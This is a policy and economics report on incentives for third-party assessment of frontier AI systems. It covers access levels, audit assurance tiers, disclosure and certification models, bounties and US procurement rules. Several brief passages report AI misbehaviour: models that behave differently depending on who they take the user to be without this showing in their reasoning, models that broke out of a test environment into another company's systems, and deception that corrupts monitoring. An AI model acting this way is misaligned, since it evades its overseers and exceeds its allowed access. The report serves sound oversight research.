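# Incentives for third-party AI risk assessment: purchasing rules, access conditions, guidance and prizes

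## What third-party AI risk assessment is and what might prompt more of it

In third-party AI risk assessment, people who neither built an AI system nor work under its developer's direction examine the system or the company behind it. They look for ways the system could do serious harm, such as helping a criminal write malicious software or acting against its users' intentions, and check whether the company's safeguards work. Aviation, food production and corporate accounting have had outside inspectors for decades, but the practice is new in AI. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), participation was voluntary at the end of 2025, and a few developers accounted for most of it. Governments can order companies to undergo assessment. Governments, data holders and private funders can also offer companies incentives to do so, through purchasing rules, conditions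 on access, published guidance and prizes.

### Who assesses, and how

In a first-party assessment, the developer tests its own model. Much of a system card, the document on abilities and risks that often accompanies a new model, comes from this testing. In a second-party assessment, the developer selects, pays and directs a contractor to do the testing. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, uses "third parties" for outsiders who design tests in specialist fields or provide extra staff when testing is busiest, but if the developer directs their work, their assessments are second-party. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested companies' models before release, is a clearer example of a third party.

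*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) describes four levels of auditor independence: self-review, review by a separate team under the same managers, review by a separate organisation that the company pays, and review by an auditor whom someone else appoints and pays and who can enforce a right of access. Most outside audits of algorithms are at the third level. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* says that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they picked. This is an overstatement, because government testers have also assessed AI systems, though they too needed the company's consent.

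Evaluators have tried to write the missing rules themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would bar AI companies from owning or governing their evaluators and forbid any payment that depends on the findings. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the Forum's longer standard, AEF-1, overlooks pending job offers and cannot address an evaluator's hope of being invited to the next round. The objection about invitations is hard to answer while developers decide which evaluators get access.

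Assessors also use different methods. An evaluation tests what a model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. For example, an assessor might give it a fixed set of hacking exercises and count how many it completes. Red-teaming is an open-ended search for failures by people acting as attackers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 one employee of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that the AI company Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. An audit uses non-public information to check a company's claims, systems or practices against a stated standard. METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models is an early example.

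Calling an assessment an "audit" guarantees little about how it was done. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published audits of AI systems, set three conditions for an audit: an independent auditor, systematic adherence to a standard, and an assessment of the whole system's risks. Most of the audits it reviewed had no external, independent auditor, and their criteria varied widely.

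### What an assessor can see

An assessor's access to an AI system limits what they can conclude about it. Most outside evaluators get only the public product, which is the lowest level of access. They can use it to prove that a harmful behaviour occurs, but it is harder to prove that the behaviour does not occur. Even a refusal is ambiguous, because a separate filter may have blocked the request before the model answered.

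A programming interface (API) lets the assessor send inputs in bulk and record the outputs. Companies sometimes also provide unreleased versions of the model or let the assessor switch off filters, which makes the results somewhat less ambiguous. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "black-box access" for any arrangement in which the assessor sees only inputs and outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends this as the minimum an auditor needs because it yields evidence about the actual system, the same test still works after the developer changes the model's design, and the auditor can repeat a query many times. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice.

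That guarantee now looks doubtful. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a non-profit lab, reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who they take the user to be. The effects were small on average. But according to Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, newer models' written reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised someone, so an assessor may not notice the change.

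Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives assessors full access to the internals, including the weights (the numerical parameters set by training), and lets them train the model further. They can then calculate which inputs are likely to make the model fail, instead of searching by trial and error as black-box testers must. They can also retrain the model to see whether a dangerous ability remains despite safety training. This helps show what the model could do if someone stole it and removed its safeguards, for which black-box tests provide only weak evidence.

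None of this shows how the company behaves. An assessor who wants to know that needs access to training data, internal test results and documents, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. This is more a separate kind of access than a higher level, since someone who has every document but cannot query the model cannot run even a simple test. Access to staff matters as much as access to documents. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as an auditor with none, and needs "access to people, primarily."

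Embedded assessment, in which evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's, is the fullest version so far, but it can still fall short. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 investigating how its models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems. They could not query the model involved, and they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Working among the staff also risks what the law professor Lilian Edwards calls "cultural capture", in which auditors make friends and stop criticising.

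### Frontier AI auditing and its four levels

Brundage and colleagues define "audit" strictly for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. In a frontier AI audit, a third party uses "deep, secure access to non-public information" to rigorously verify a developer's claims about safety and security and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Verification alone would reward a company for claiming almost nothing. If a firm says only that it thought about safety before release, an auditor can confirm that without giving anyone useful information.

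They also want auditors to judge the whole company, because a correct finding about one product can mislead. For example, a company's public chatbot may be well guarded while an internal version with wider permissions is not. They propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how far a reader can rely on a given audit.

| Level | Typical time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
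|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal records, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
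| 3, high | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

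Brundage and colleagues say their cost estimates are loose guesses. They count METR's review of the sabotage report among the first level 1 audits, and in January 2026 they thought levels 3 and 4 could not be reached without heavy investment. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have a stake in the market they describe. The levels are still useful, because an auditor who uses them has to state what the audit could not have found.

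### Why a company may buy too little

A frontier developer can probably afford these fees, but assessment has more serious drawbacks. Outsiders who see training methods or model weights might leak them. A bad finding can damage a company's reputation or come up in a lawsuit, and answering an assessor's questions takes staff away from their usual work. Charnock and colleagues think supervision, vetting and agreed rules on publication can reduce these problems, as they do in other industries that admit inspectors, but do not expect them to eliminate the problems entirely.

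Much of the benefit of an assessment goes to people outside the company being assessed. Users and bystanders are safer if an assessor catches a dangerous fault. Insurers and business customers get information they could not have gathered themselves. Rivals gain too, because auditors who work for several companies carry good practice from one to the next, and because one firm's accident can set back a whole industry, as the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did. A company that weighs only its own gains and losses will ignore most of these benefits. A less careful competitor may also make the same safety claims without paying anyone to check them.

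This argument rests on incentives, and nobody has measured the shortfall. Companies do benefit from paying for assessments, because they find faults before customers do, can reassure wary buyers, and may have useful evidence if someone sues. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to host embedded evaluators, though no law required it. But a company can withdraw a promise, and under voluntary arrangements developers have had a good deal of influence over the timing, scope and publication of assessments.

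### When more assessment does not help

More assessment could also make matters worse. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Miranda Bogen, Matt O'Shaughnessy and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva, Center for Democracy and Technology, September 2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most consequential risks, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

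The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) credits outside assessment with fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise than internal review. It also argues that effective assessment requires careful regulation and has to overcome open problems: tests often fail to measure what their designers intend, nobody can foresee every use or misuse of a general-purpose system, and experts disagree about which risks matter most.

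Some proposals would limit a developer's legal liability if it submits to audits. Brundage and colleagues, who favour auditing, say that broad protection in return for a shallow audit by unqualified people would leave almost everyone worse off. The public would lose a legal remedy without learning anything reliable.

### Four incentives short of an order

A procurement rule is a condition that a government sets for its suppliers. For example, a rule could require an audit at a stated assurance level before a health or defence agency buys an AI service. Brundage and colleagues see this as a middle course between a general mandate and inaction, but concede that its reach is limited because some developers do not sell to governments and a few hardly sell to anyone.

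Access conditions can encourage third-party assessment in two ways. An organisation that holds valuable data, such as a hospital, can refuse to share it with developers whose systems no outsider has assessed. A rule can also require a company to open its own data or models to outside researchers, who otherwise risk account bans or legal threats. These risks have led to interest in safe harbours, which are legal protections for good-faith testers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) includes them among the tools for greater transparency.

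Guidance describes good assessment for companies and their customers, but they are free to ignore it. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) is a plan to develop the market for AI assurance services. Published guidance may carry more weight later if insurers or courts start to treat following it as ordinary prudence.

Prizes pay people who look for faults. An inducement prize goes to whoever reaches a goal announced in advance, and a bug bounty pays for each valid report of a fault. Software companies have used bounties for years, but Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* found no comparable system for general-purpose AI. The think tank interface has urged the EU and its member states to fund competitions and grants so that there are enough assessors to meet demand.

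A legal mandate, such as Illinois's requirement that large frontier developers hire an outside auditor every year, applies even to companies that would rather refuse, while the four incentives work only on companies that want the contract, the data, the good reputation or the help. Some arrangements fall in between, such as the White House accord on AI. Desai (2026), whose firm sells AI assurance, sees a "giant loophole" in that accord (*Schellman CEO*). Incentives are easier than mandates to try on a small scale and to withdraw if they fail. This is an advantage while the standards are unsettled, because requiring audits against a poor standard makes that standard compulsory.

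### Three ways to judge an incentive

The simplest outcome to observe is whether an assessment takes place. Researchers can count audits, contracts or bounty reports before and after a rule changes. But this count can rise without anyone learning anything about the risks. A buyer who asks for a certificate rewards suppliers for having one, however weak the assessment behind it, and a supplier free to choose its auditor may look for a lenient one.

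Accuracy is harder to establish. An assessor can clear a dangerous system or flag a harmless one, and the published report will look much the same as a correct one. The best check is to have a second assessor repeat the work with the same access, or to have several auditors judge the same evidence and compare their conclusions. Both are expensive, so studies that measure accuracy directly deserve more weight than studies that only count assessments.

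The most important outcome for the public is whether the company acts, by repairing the fault, delaying a release or changing its practices. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in the UK and the US found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examines the public evidence of such responses. But it is hard to tell what caused a company to act. A developer that expects an inspection may fix its worst problems beforehand, so the assessor finds little even though the incentive worked.

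## What economic theory predicts about each incentive

### When a company agrees to an assessment

A company that is free to refuse an assessment will compare what it stands to gain with what it would pay and risk. Let *M* be the profit on the contracts it hopes to win, and *w* the amount by which an assessment raises its chance of winning them. *A* is the value of any data or model access that the assessment unlocks. Against these stand *C*, the cost of the assessment, *q*, the chance of a damaging finding, and *L*, the loss such a finding would cause through lost customers, lawsuits or delay. The company commissions the assessment if

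*wM + A > C + qL*

Suppose a supplier is competing for a contract worth $20 million to it, an assessment would raise its chance of winning by 10 percentage points, and no gated access is on offer. The expected gain from the assessment is $2 million. If the assessment costs $500,000 and has a 20% chance of producing a finding that would cost the supplier $10 million, the expected cost is $2.5 million and the supplier declines. If the supplier can keep the findings confidential, so that a bad one costs it only $5 million, the expected cost falls to $1.5 million and it accepts.

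A procurement rule raises *w*. If a company had a 30% chance of winning the contracts and the government now excludes unassessed bidders, *w* is 0.3, the gain is $6 million, and the company accepts an assessment even if the findings will be public. The rule gives no incentive to a developer with no government customers, because its *M* is zero. An access condition raises *A*, and in the original example an *A* above $500,000 would be enough for the company to accept. Guidance can lower *C* by sparing each company the work of designing an assessment from scratch, or raise *w* if buyers start asking for what it describes. Prizes pay the outsider instead of the company, so they need a different model.

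Companies usually know something about their own *q*, the chance of a damaging finding. With public findings and the other numbers unchanged, only companies with a *q* below 15% gain from an assessment, so the companies that most need an outside assessment don't volunteer. A series of clean voluntary reports is therefore weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

Confidentiality brings in riskier companies, up to a *q* of 30%, but it has drawbacks for the public. In the example, one assessment in five uncovers something damaging, and buyers cannot tell that supplier from the other four. The company also has less reason to fix the fault. Suppose a repair costs $8 million and would avert the whole loss. The company would make the repair if the report were going to be published, because doing so would save it $10 million, but not if the report were confidential, because it would then save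 only $5 million. Still, this company would have refused an assessment with publication, and nobody would have found the fault. Under confidentiality, it will at least make the cheap repairs. Which arrangement is better depends on how many serious faults are cheap to fix, which cannot be determined from theory.

Much of *L* comes from the law. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for insuring AI agents, describes companies and insurers that call lawyers before safety engineers and hide the results of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Its evidence comes from cyber insurance, but according to the paper, there is no reason to expect AI to be different. Economists noticed the same problem in drug testing. A company that must publish every study of side effects may run fewer studies, according to *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010),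 a review of the theory and evidence.

Self-attestation can remove the incentive to get an outside assessment, because suppliers will sign a statement instead if a purchasing rule accepts either. Suppose a supplier can sign a statement for $20,000 and buyers give it the same weight as an outside assessment. The statement yields $1.98 million on average and the confidential assessment yields $500,000, so the supplier signs the statement. It would pay for the assessment only if buyers gave it a further advantage of 7.4 percentage points over a supplier with a signed statement.

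The inequality leaves out the value of finding a fault before a customer does, which would make companies more willing to be assessed. It also leaves out the safety of everyone else.

### Why silence should give a company away

Buyers may not need any rule. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, sellers voluntarily disclose their quality because buyers assume the worst of any seller who does not.

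Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, each seller knows its own, and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. If no seller discloses its quality, buyers pay 50, so every seller above 50 does better by proving its quality. Once those sellers do, the rest average 25, and sellers between 25 and 50 gain by disclosing too. The average of the silent group keeps halving until only the worst seller has nothing to gain. Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked for AI safety, customers would infer that a developer that published no outside assessment had the worst product on the market.

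If disclosure is costly, the process stops partway. Suppose proof costs 10. A seller of quality *x* gets *x* − 10 if it discloses. If everyone below *x* is silent, buyers pay *x*/2 for a silent seller's product. The two are equal at *x* = 20, so sellers below 20 stay silent. With a cost of 30, the dividing line is 60, and buyers pay 30 for a silent seller's product whether its quality is 5 or 55. At a cost of 50 or more, nobody discloses. Costs include leaked trade secrets and staff time as well as fees, so a company can have a good safety record and still find it too expensive to prove.

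The process also stops, even when disclosure is free, if some sellers have never tested their product and buyers cannot tell which. The accounting theorist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that a seller with bad results can then pretend to have none. In the same market, if half the sellers are untested, sellers who know their quality is below about 41 keep quiet. This fits AI well, since a developer can often say truthfully that nobody has yet tested for a given risk.

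Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind full unravelling, including that quality has a single dimension, that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence, and that buyers know the range of quality available. Few of the eight hold for frontier AI. A model can be good at refusing to help with weapons but bad at protecting private data, and no one knows how safe the safest available system is. When a whole industry's products share a danger, even the better firms may prefer silence, as cigarette makers did, because any disclosure would reduce demand for everyone's product. A company with good results this year may also withhold them to avoid creating an expectation that it will publish next year's.

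Companies can also choose what to disclose. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) notes that AI suppliers can highlight favourable benchmarks and under-report limitations and safety risks. Repeated testing makes selective reporting easier. If an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing a noisy test by luck, a developer that runs five independent versions of the test and publishes only the best result has a 67% chance of being able to report a pass.

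*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) analyses a sender that publicly commits to one experiment and can then secretly run more and choose which results to reveal. The sender does worse than if it could commit to running no extra experiments, provided that it could benefit from choosing which results to reveal and the audience is sufficiently uncertain how many extra experiments it can run. An honest developer would therefore gain from a public register of planned tests, or from an assessor who can see every test the developer ran, though the model doesn't include such an assessor.

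However, a company's silence does not always mean it has bad news to hide. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) combines several standard models in one framework and finds that uncertainty about the cost of disclosure, apart from its size, can lead firms to disclose bad news systematically. A buyer who does not know what disclosure would cost a company can easily misread both its silence and its disclosures.

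The economist Boyan Jovanovic found that when cost is the only obstacle to unravelling, a government mandate produces more disclosure than is worth paying for. That result concerns what sellers and buyers gain from trade, so it carries less weight for a system that could harm people who never bought it. However, if a mandate covers only one dimension of quality, firms may improve that one and neglect the others.

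### Assessors who depend on the companies they assess

The analysis so far assumes that the assessor tells the truth, but an assessor has a reason to be lenient when the company it assesses chooses and pays it. Suppose a lenient report would bring in $300,000 of future fees, and the chance of detection is 10%. The penalty for leniency includes fines, lost reputation and lost clients. Its expected value is a tenth of its full amount, so it must reach $3 million before leniency stops being profitable. Many AI evaluators are small organisations that could not pay $3 million, and threatening a penalty larger than an assessor's assets adds no further deterrence. Raising the chance of detection is more promising, because at 50% a penalty of $600,000 is enough.

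Dranove and Jin note that smog-check inspectors may pass failing cars because a reputation for leniency attracts customers, and that motor vehicle departments respond by sending anonymous testers to the garages. Repeating a sample of AI assessments would provide a similar check on assessors.

The other remedy is to remove the $300,000. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, pools run by a regulator, industry levies and payments from business customers as alternative sources of an auditor's fee, but recommend none of them because the evidence is limited. If the company has no say over the assessor's next job, the assessor earns nothing by being lenient. An assigned assessor may still be careless, since a flat fee pays the same for a day's testing as for a week's. It may also be hoping for a career in the industry. A field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, tested a package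 of such changes.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that frontier companies control the terms whether they invite an evaluator or hire one. The prospect of another invitation therefore gives an unpaid evaluator the same kind of incentive that the prospect of another fee gives a paid one.

Competition between assessors lets companies shop for the highest rating, which can inflate published ratings even when every assessor is honest. For example, two honest assessors might each be equally likely, independently, to rate a product 10 points too high or 10 points too low. If a company consults both and publishes only the higher rating, that rating will be 10 points too high three times in four and 10 points too low once in four, or 5 points too high on average. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro's *The Credit Ratings Game*,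 a model of the bond-rating industry, predicts that agencies inflate ratings more when more buyers take them at face value, and that shopping can make two competing agencies less efficient than one.

Reputation is the usual answer to these worries. In *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, Strausz shows that a certifier stays honest if the future profit it would lose is larger than the bribe it could take today. Honest certification therefore needs high prices, possibly higher than a monopolist would choose to charge. It also favours a single large certifier, which has more future business to lose. This is a problem for a government that wants a cheap and competitive market in AI assessment, because a purchasing rule that pushes fees down can weaken assessors' reason to be honest.

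### How much a certifier reveals

An honest certifier can still profit from withholding information. Alessandro Lizzeri's *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999) considers a monopoly certifier that can measure quality perfectly and reveal as much or as little as it likes. In a class of markets, it profits most by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard. In the extreme case, every seller meets the standard, so the certificate gives buyers no information about quality.

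Sellers may pay for such a certificate just to avoid suspicion. Suppose quality again runs evenly from 0 to 100 and buyers assume that an uncertified seller has quality 0. If every seller buys the certificate, a certified product sells for the average, 50. The certifier can therefore charge almost 50 and every seller will pay, even though buyers learn nothing. An AI safety certificate could likewise become universal and lucrative without identifying any unsafe system.

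Lizzeri also shows that competition among certifiers can lead to full revelation, a more encouraging result than the models of shopping give. The results differ partly because competition is much less effective when buyers do not know which assessors a company consulted and dropped.

But a less detailed certificate can leave the market better informed. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) drops Lizzeri's assumption that sellers know their own quality before they apply. In its model, the certifier charges so much for a precise certificate that only some sellers pay for it, and buyers cannot tell sellers with bad results from those who never applied. A coarser certificate sells to every seller at a lower fee, which can reveal more overall. The paper compares the pass/fail Energy Star label, which covers 96% of the US dishwasher market, with the much finer credit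 ratings, which only about half of US municipal bonds carry.

Asseyer and Weksler's argument is a reason not to require the most demanding frontier audit for every contract. But the coarse certificate they favour distinguishes among the better products and groups the worst together, so a buyer cannot tell a mediocre system from a dangerous one. Certifiers can make this problem worse by withholding details. Harbaugh and Rasmusen's *Coarse Grades* observes that pass/fail certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing company, typically keep exact test results confidential.

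### Contests and bounties

Prizes change who does the searching. The simplest model of a contest has *n* identical entrants who compete for a prize *V*, and each entrant's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending. If entrant *i* spends *G* and all entrants together spend *S*, its expected profit is *V* × *G*/*S* − *G*. It adds spending until the last dollar raises its expected winnings by a dollar. With identical entrants, each spends

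(*n* − 1)*V*/*n*²

as Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, derives. Ten entrants competing for $100,000 spend $9,000 each, or $90,000 in total. The sponsor gets almost its whole prize back in effort, and each entrant expects a profit of only $1,000.

Adding entrants to the contest raises total spending but lowers what each entrant spends. Two entrants would spend $25,000 each, for a total of $50,000, while a hundred would spend $990 each, for a total of $99,000. The larger contest is better value for a sponsor that wants many people to try simple attacks on an AI model. But if a flaw takes $20,000 of work to uncover, a hundred people who each stop at $990 would not find it.

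Entrants also spend less when the judging is unreliable. In Corchón's more general formula, each entrant's spending is proportional to how strongly spending affects the chance of winning. If that effect is halved because judges cannot reliably tell a serious fault from a trivial one, each of the ten entrants spends $4,500.

The formula assumes identical entrants who care only about average winnings. Real entrants differ in skill, and some want publicity or enjoy the work. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* cites laboratory experiments in which people often spent more than the formula predicts. A sponsor can more safely rely on the direction of the predicted effects than on the dollar figures.

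A bug bounty has no fixed number of winners, so the hunter faces a stopping problem. A hunter should keep searching as long as the hourly chance of success times the reward exceeds what they could earn elsewhere in an hour. With a reward of $15,000 and a 1% chance per hour, an hour of searching is worth $150, so a hunter who could earn $100 elsewhere continues. Once the easy faults have been found and the chance falls to 0.5%, an hour is worth only $75 and the hunter stops. Doubling the reward would bring that hunter back until the chance fell to about 0.33%.

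*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) found that in software bounties, rewards rose for each further bug a person found in a programme, but the chance of finding another fell faster, so researchers had good reason to switch programmes. It also found that the launch of a new programme reduced submissions to existing ones. If the same holds for AI, a new bounty will draw some of its testers away from other companies' bounties, and the number of reports it receives will overstate what it adds.

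The stopping rule also leaves out attackers, who search for the same faults. Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang's *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) models the search for severe software flaws as a race between hunters who report them and criminals who exploit them. In the model, a higher bounty makes hunters search harder, so they find flaws first more often. The model assumes that the vendor patches any flaw it learns about, but whether an AI company would act on a report is one of the main uncertainties.

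Reports are also costly to read, and the cost is growing now that AI tools can write them by the thousand. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) adds this cost to the race between researchers and attackers, along with the entry barriers that bounty platforms use to deter junk reports, such as deposits and compulsory demonstrations. These barriers burden honest researchers but not attackers. In the paper's calibrated example, a higher barrier cuts the number of expert bug hunters from about 26 to 9. If reading reports costs nothing, the vendor's total cost rises by 9%, because attackers win more often. The loss almost disappears at a moderate reading cost, and the vendor gains once the reading cost passes a threshold. That threshold is higher for vendors with more to lose from a breach, so the companies with the most dangerous systems should be the slowest to put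 up barriers. Where the threshold lies depends on the assumption that the number of reports rises in step with search effort.

### Formal models of AI assessment

Economists developed most of this theory by studying bonds, appliances and software. A few recent models address AI directly, and each covers part of the problem.

*Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) comes closest to modelling an audit. It concerns the duty to remove a person's data from a trained model. The operator chooses how thoroughly to remove the data, knowing that thorough removal makes the model worse, while an auditor simultaneously chooses how intensively to inspect. An operator that fails the inspection pays a fine and still has to remove the data properly. The operator's behaviour depends on the chance of detection and the size of the penalty, as the assessor's does in the leniency calculation above. But this auditor works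 for the public, and the operator cannot refuse the inspection.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a provider that sells access to its AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that run chatbots on it. The firms bear the cost when a chatbot misbehaves. The provider benefits from safety work only through the fees it can negotiate, so it may invest too little in safety. Minimum safety standards raise that investment, though strict ones cut profits and could drive the provider out of the market. The analysis excludes catastrophic risks and does not include an assessor, but it is relevant to procurement. A rule that requires assessment of the company selling a chatbot to the government may not cover the developer of the underlying AI model unless it extends to the company's suppliers.

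An older model, *Both eyes open* (2023), describes private regulators who compete to oversee AI companies, and warns that some payment schemes don't attract good regulators. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) considers a cost that the usual disclosure models omit. Evidence that an AI model is dangerous also shows competitors what it can do. This cost belongs in *L*, and it gives developers a legitimate reason for confidentiality, though they can also use it as an excuse.

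In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulate six AI providers, an evaluator, customers, funders, the media and a regulator, with language models making some of the strategic decisions. When the evaluator kept its test questions private, scores matched customers' satisfaction more closely on most tests but less closely on a few. They rightly present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, since they chose the customers' needs and the scoring rules.

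None of these 2026 models covers the whole process, from a developer's decision to commission an assessment, through the choice of assessor, to the decision to fix what the assessor finds. People who design incentives have to combine the analyses of each stage themselves, and an error about one stage can reverse the result for another.

### Predictions that evidence can test

| Change | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
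|---|---|---|
| Buyers exclude unassessed suppliers | More assessments, mainly among companies that sell a lot to those buyers | An equal rise among companies that sell them nothing |
| Buyers accept self-attestation on equal terms | Many more statements, few more assessments | Companies keep paying for assessments that win them no extra business |
| Companies may keep findings confidential | More assessments, but fewer expensive repairs per fault found | Companies repair confidential and published faults at the same rate |
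| Someone else chooses and pays the assessor | More adverse findings, and closer agreement with repeat assessments | No change in either |
| A sponsor raises a bounty | More faults of the kind that take long to find | More reports, all of them trivial |
| More entrants compete for the same prize | Less effort from each, slightly more in total | Each entrant works as hard as before |

The bounty prediction has had a good test outside AI safety. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) found that Google received more high-value bugs after it raised its top rewards in 2024. Theory gives no single prediction about competition among assessors, because the answer depends on whether buyers can see which assessors a company consulted and rejected. Predictions about repair are less certain than predictions about whether an assessment takes place, because they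 depend on the cost of the repair, which only the company knows.

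## What government purchasing rules ask AI suppliers to show

A purchasing rule gives a supplier a reason to pay for an outside assessment only if the buyer will not accept something cheaper. The rule's text shows what proof the buyer accepts, who must assess the system, who may check the supplier's proof, and what happens after a failure. None of the main US federal rules appears to require an AI supplier to hire an outside assessor. Agencies may test what they buy, but otherwise they rely mostly on documents that suppliers write about their own products. Canada requires an independent review of some systems, but the department that uses the system is responsible for it.

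### The White House memoranda

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, tells US agencies how to use and buy AI in numbered memoranda. These bind the agencies, which apply them to suppliers through contracts. M-24-10, from March 2024, dealt with agencies' use of AI. If a system could affect people's rights or safety, the agency had to assess its likely impact, test it in realistic conditions and arrange an independent evaluation. One of the agency's own offices, which had not helped develop the system, did this evaluation by reviewing the documents and test results. Such an office is independent of the supplier, but colleagues elsewhere in the agency may be keen to launch the system.

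In September 2024, OMB's director turned these duties into contract terms. *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024), the memorandum known as M-24-18, required agencies to secure enough access and time to test such systems in real conditions, including access for outsiders testing on an agency's behalf. Agencies also had to use their own test data, which vendors should not see where practicable, and no contract could stop an agency from disclosing its testing methods and results.

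However, the memorandum let agencies accept a vendor's own test results if they were detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, though this level of detail was required only "if practicable". For discrimination, the vendor could submit either its own results or an equally detailed third-party evaluation. In the firmest outside check, Young told agencies to require vendors to submit facial recognition systems to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for testing, again where practicable. An agency had to stop using an AI system if it could not put the required safeguards in place.

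These testing terms took effect on 1 December 2024, and the Trump administration replaced both memoranda on 3 April 2025. Four months is too short to show whether suppliers would have commissioned more assessments.

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10 but keeps much of it for "high-impact" uses of AI. Agencies must test a system before they deploy it. If they cannot see the model or its data, they can query the service and observe the outputs, or give the supplier test data and collect the results, in which case the supplier runs the test itself. Someone at the agency who did not work on the system must also review the case for using it. M-25-22, which covers purchasing, favours American products and tells agencies to try out competing products before they award a contract, where practicable, and to keep the ability to monitor the one they choose.

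M-26-04, from December 2025, carries out an executive order against buying AI models with "ideological biases or social agendas", as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) puts it. Agencies that buy large language models must ask for the supplier's acceptable-use policy, a system card or similar document, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad outputs. They can ask for more, including the results of the supplier's bias tests. The supplier writes all of this itself. The memorandum does not require an outside evaluation, though a system card may report one.

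### Three versions of one contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs the large framework contracts through which many US agencies buy software. In March 2026 it published a draft AI clause for these contracts, GSAR 552.239-7001, which builds on M-25-22, according to JD Supra's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts*. GSA rewrote the clause in June and issued a final text that took effect on 19 October. Suppliers negotiated some of the duties down between the first draft and the final text.

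GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gave the government a right to run automated tests "at any time using its own benchmarks". The tests could cover bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else the government chose. They would run on the system as government staff used it, so a supplier could not submit a specially prepared version. The supplier had to provide the tools for testing. The government could keep its questions and methods secret, which makes it harder to train a model to pass.

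The draft also required suppliers to hand over documents on request, including system cards, known limitations and whatever an agency needed for the impact assessment under M-25-21. But the requirement covered "existing commercial documentation", so a supplier without an outside assessment did not have to obtain one. If the system did badly in tests, the government could suspend its use until the supplier fixed the problem. A supplier could lose the contract over a failed safety test, but it would owe the cost of removing the system only if the agency ended the contract over the principles on unbiased AI.

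The draft required suppliers to report within seven days any change that weakened a model's guardrails, but it also said the system "must not refuse" to produce outputs because of the supplier's own discretionary policies. Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* warned that the second requirement could override developers' built-in guardrails. The same refusals of dangerous requests that let a developer pass an outside assessment might then have put it in breach of the contract.

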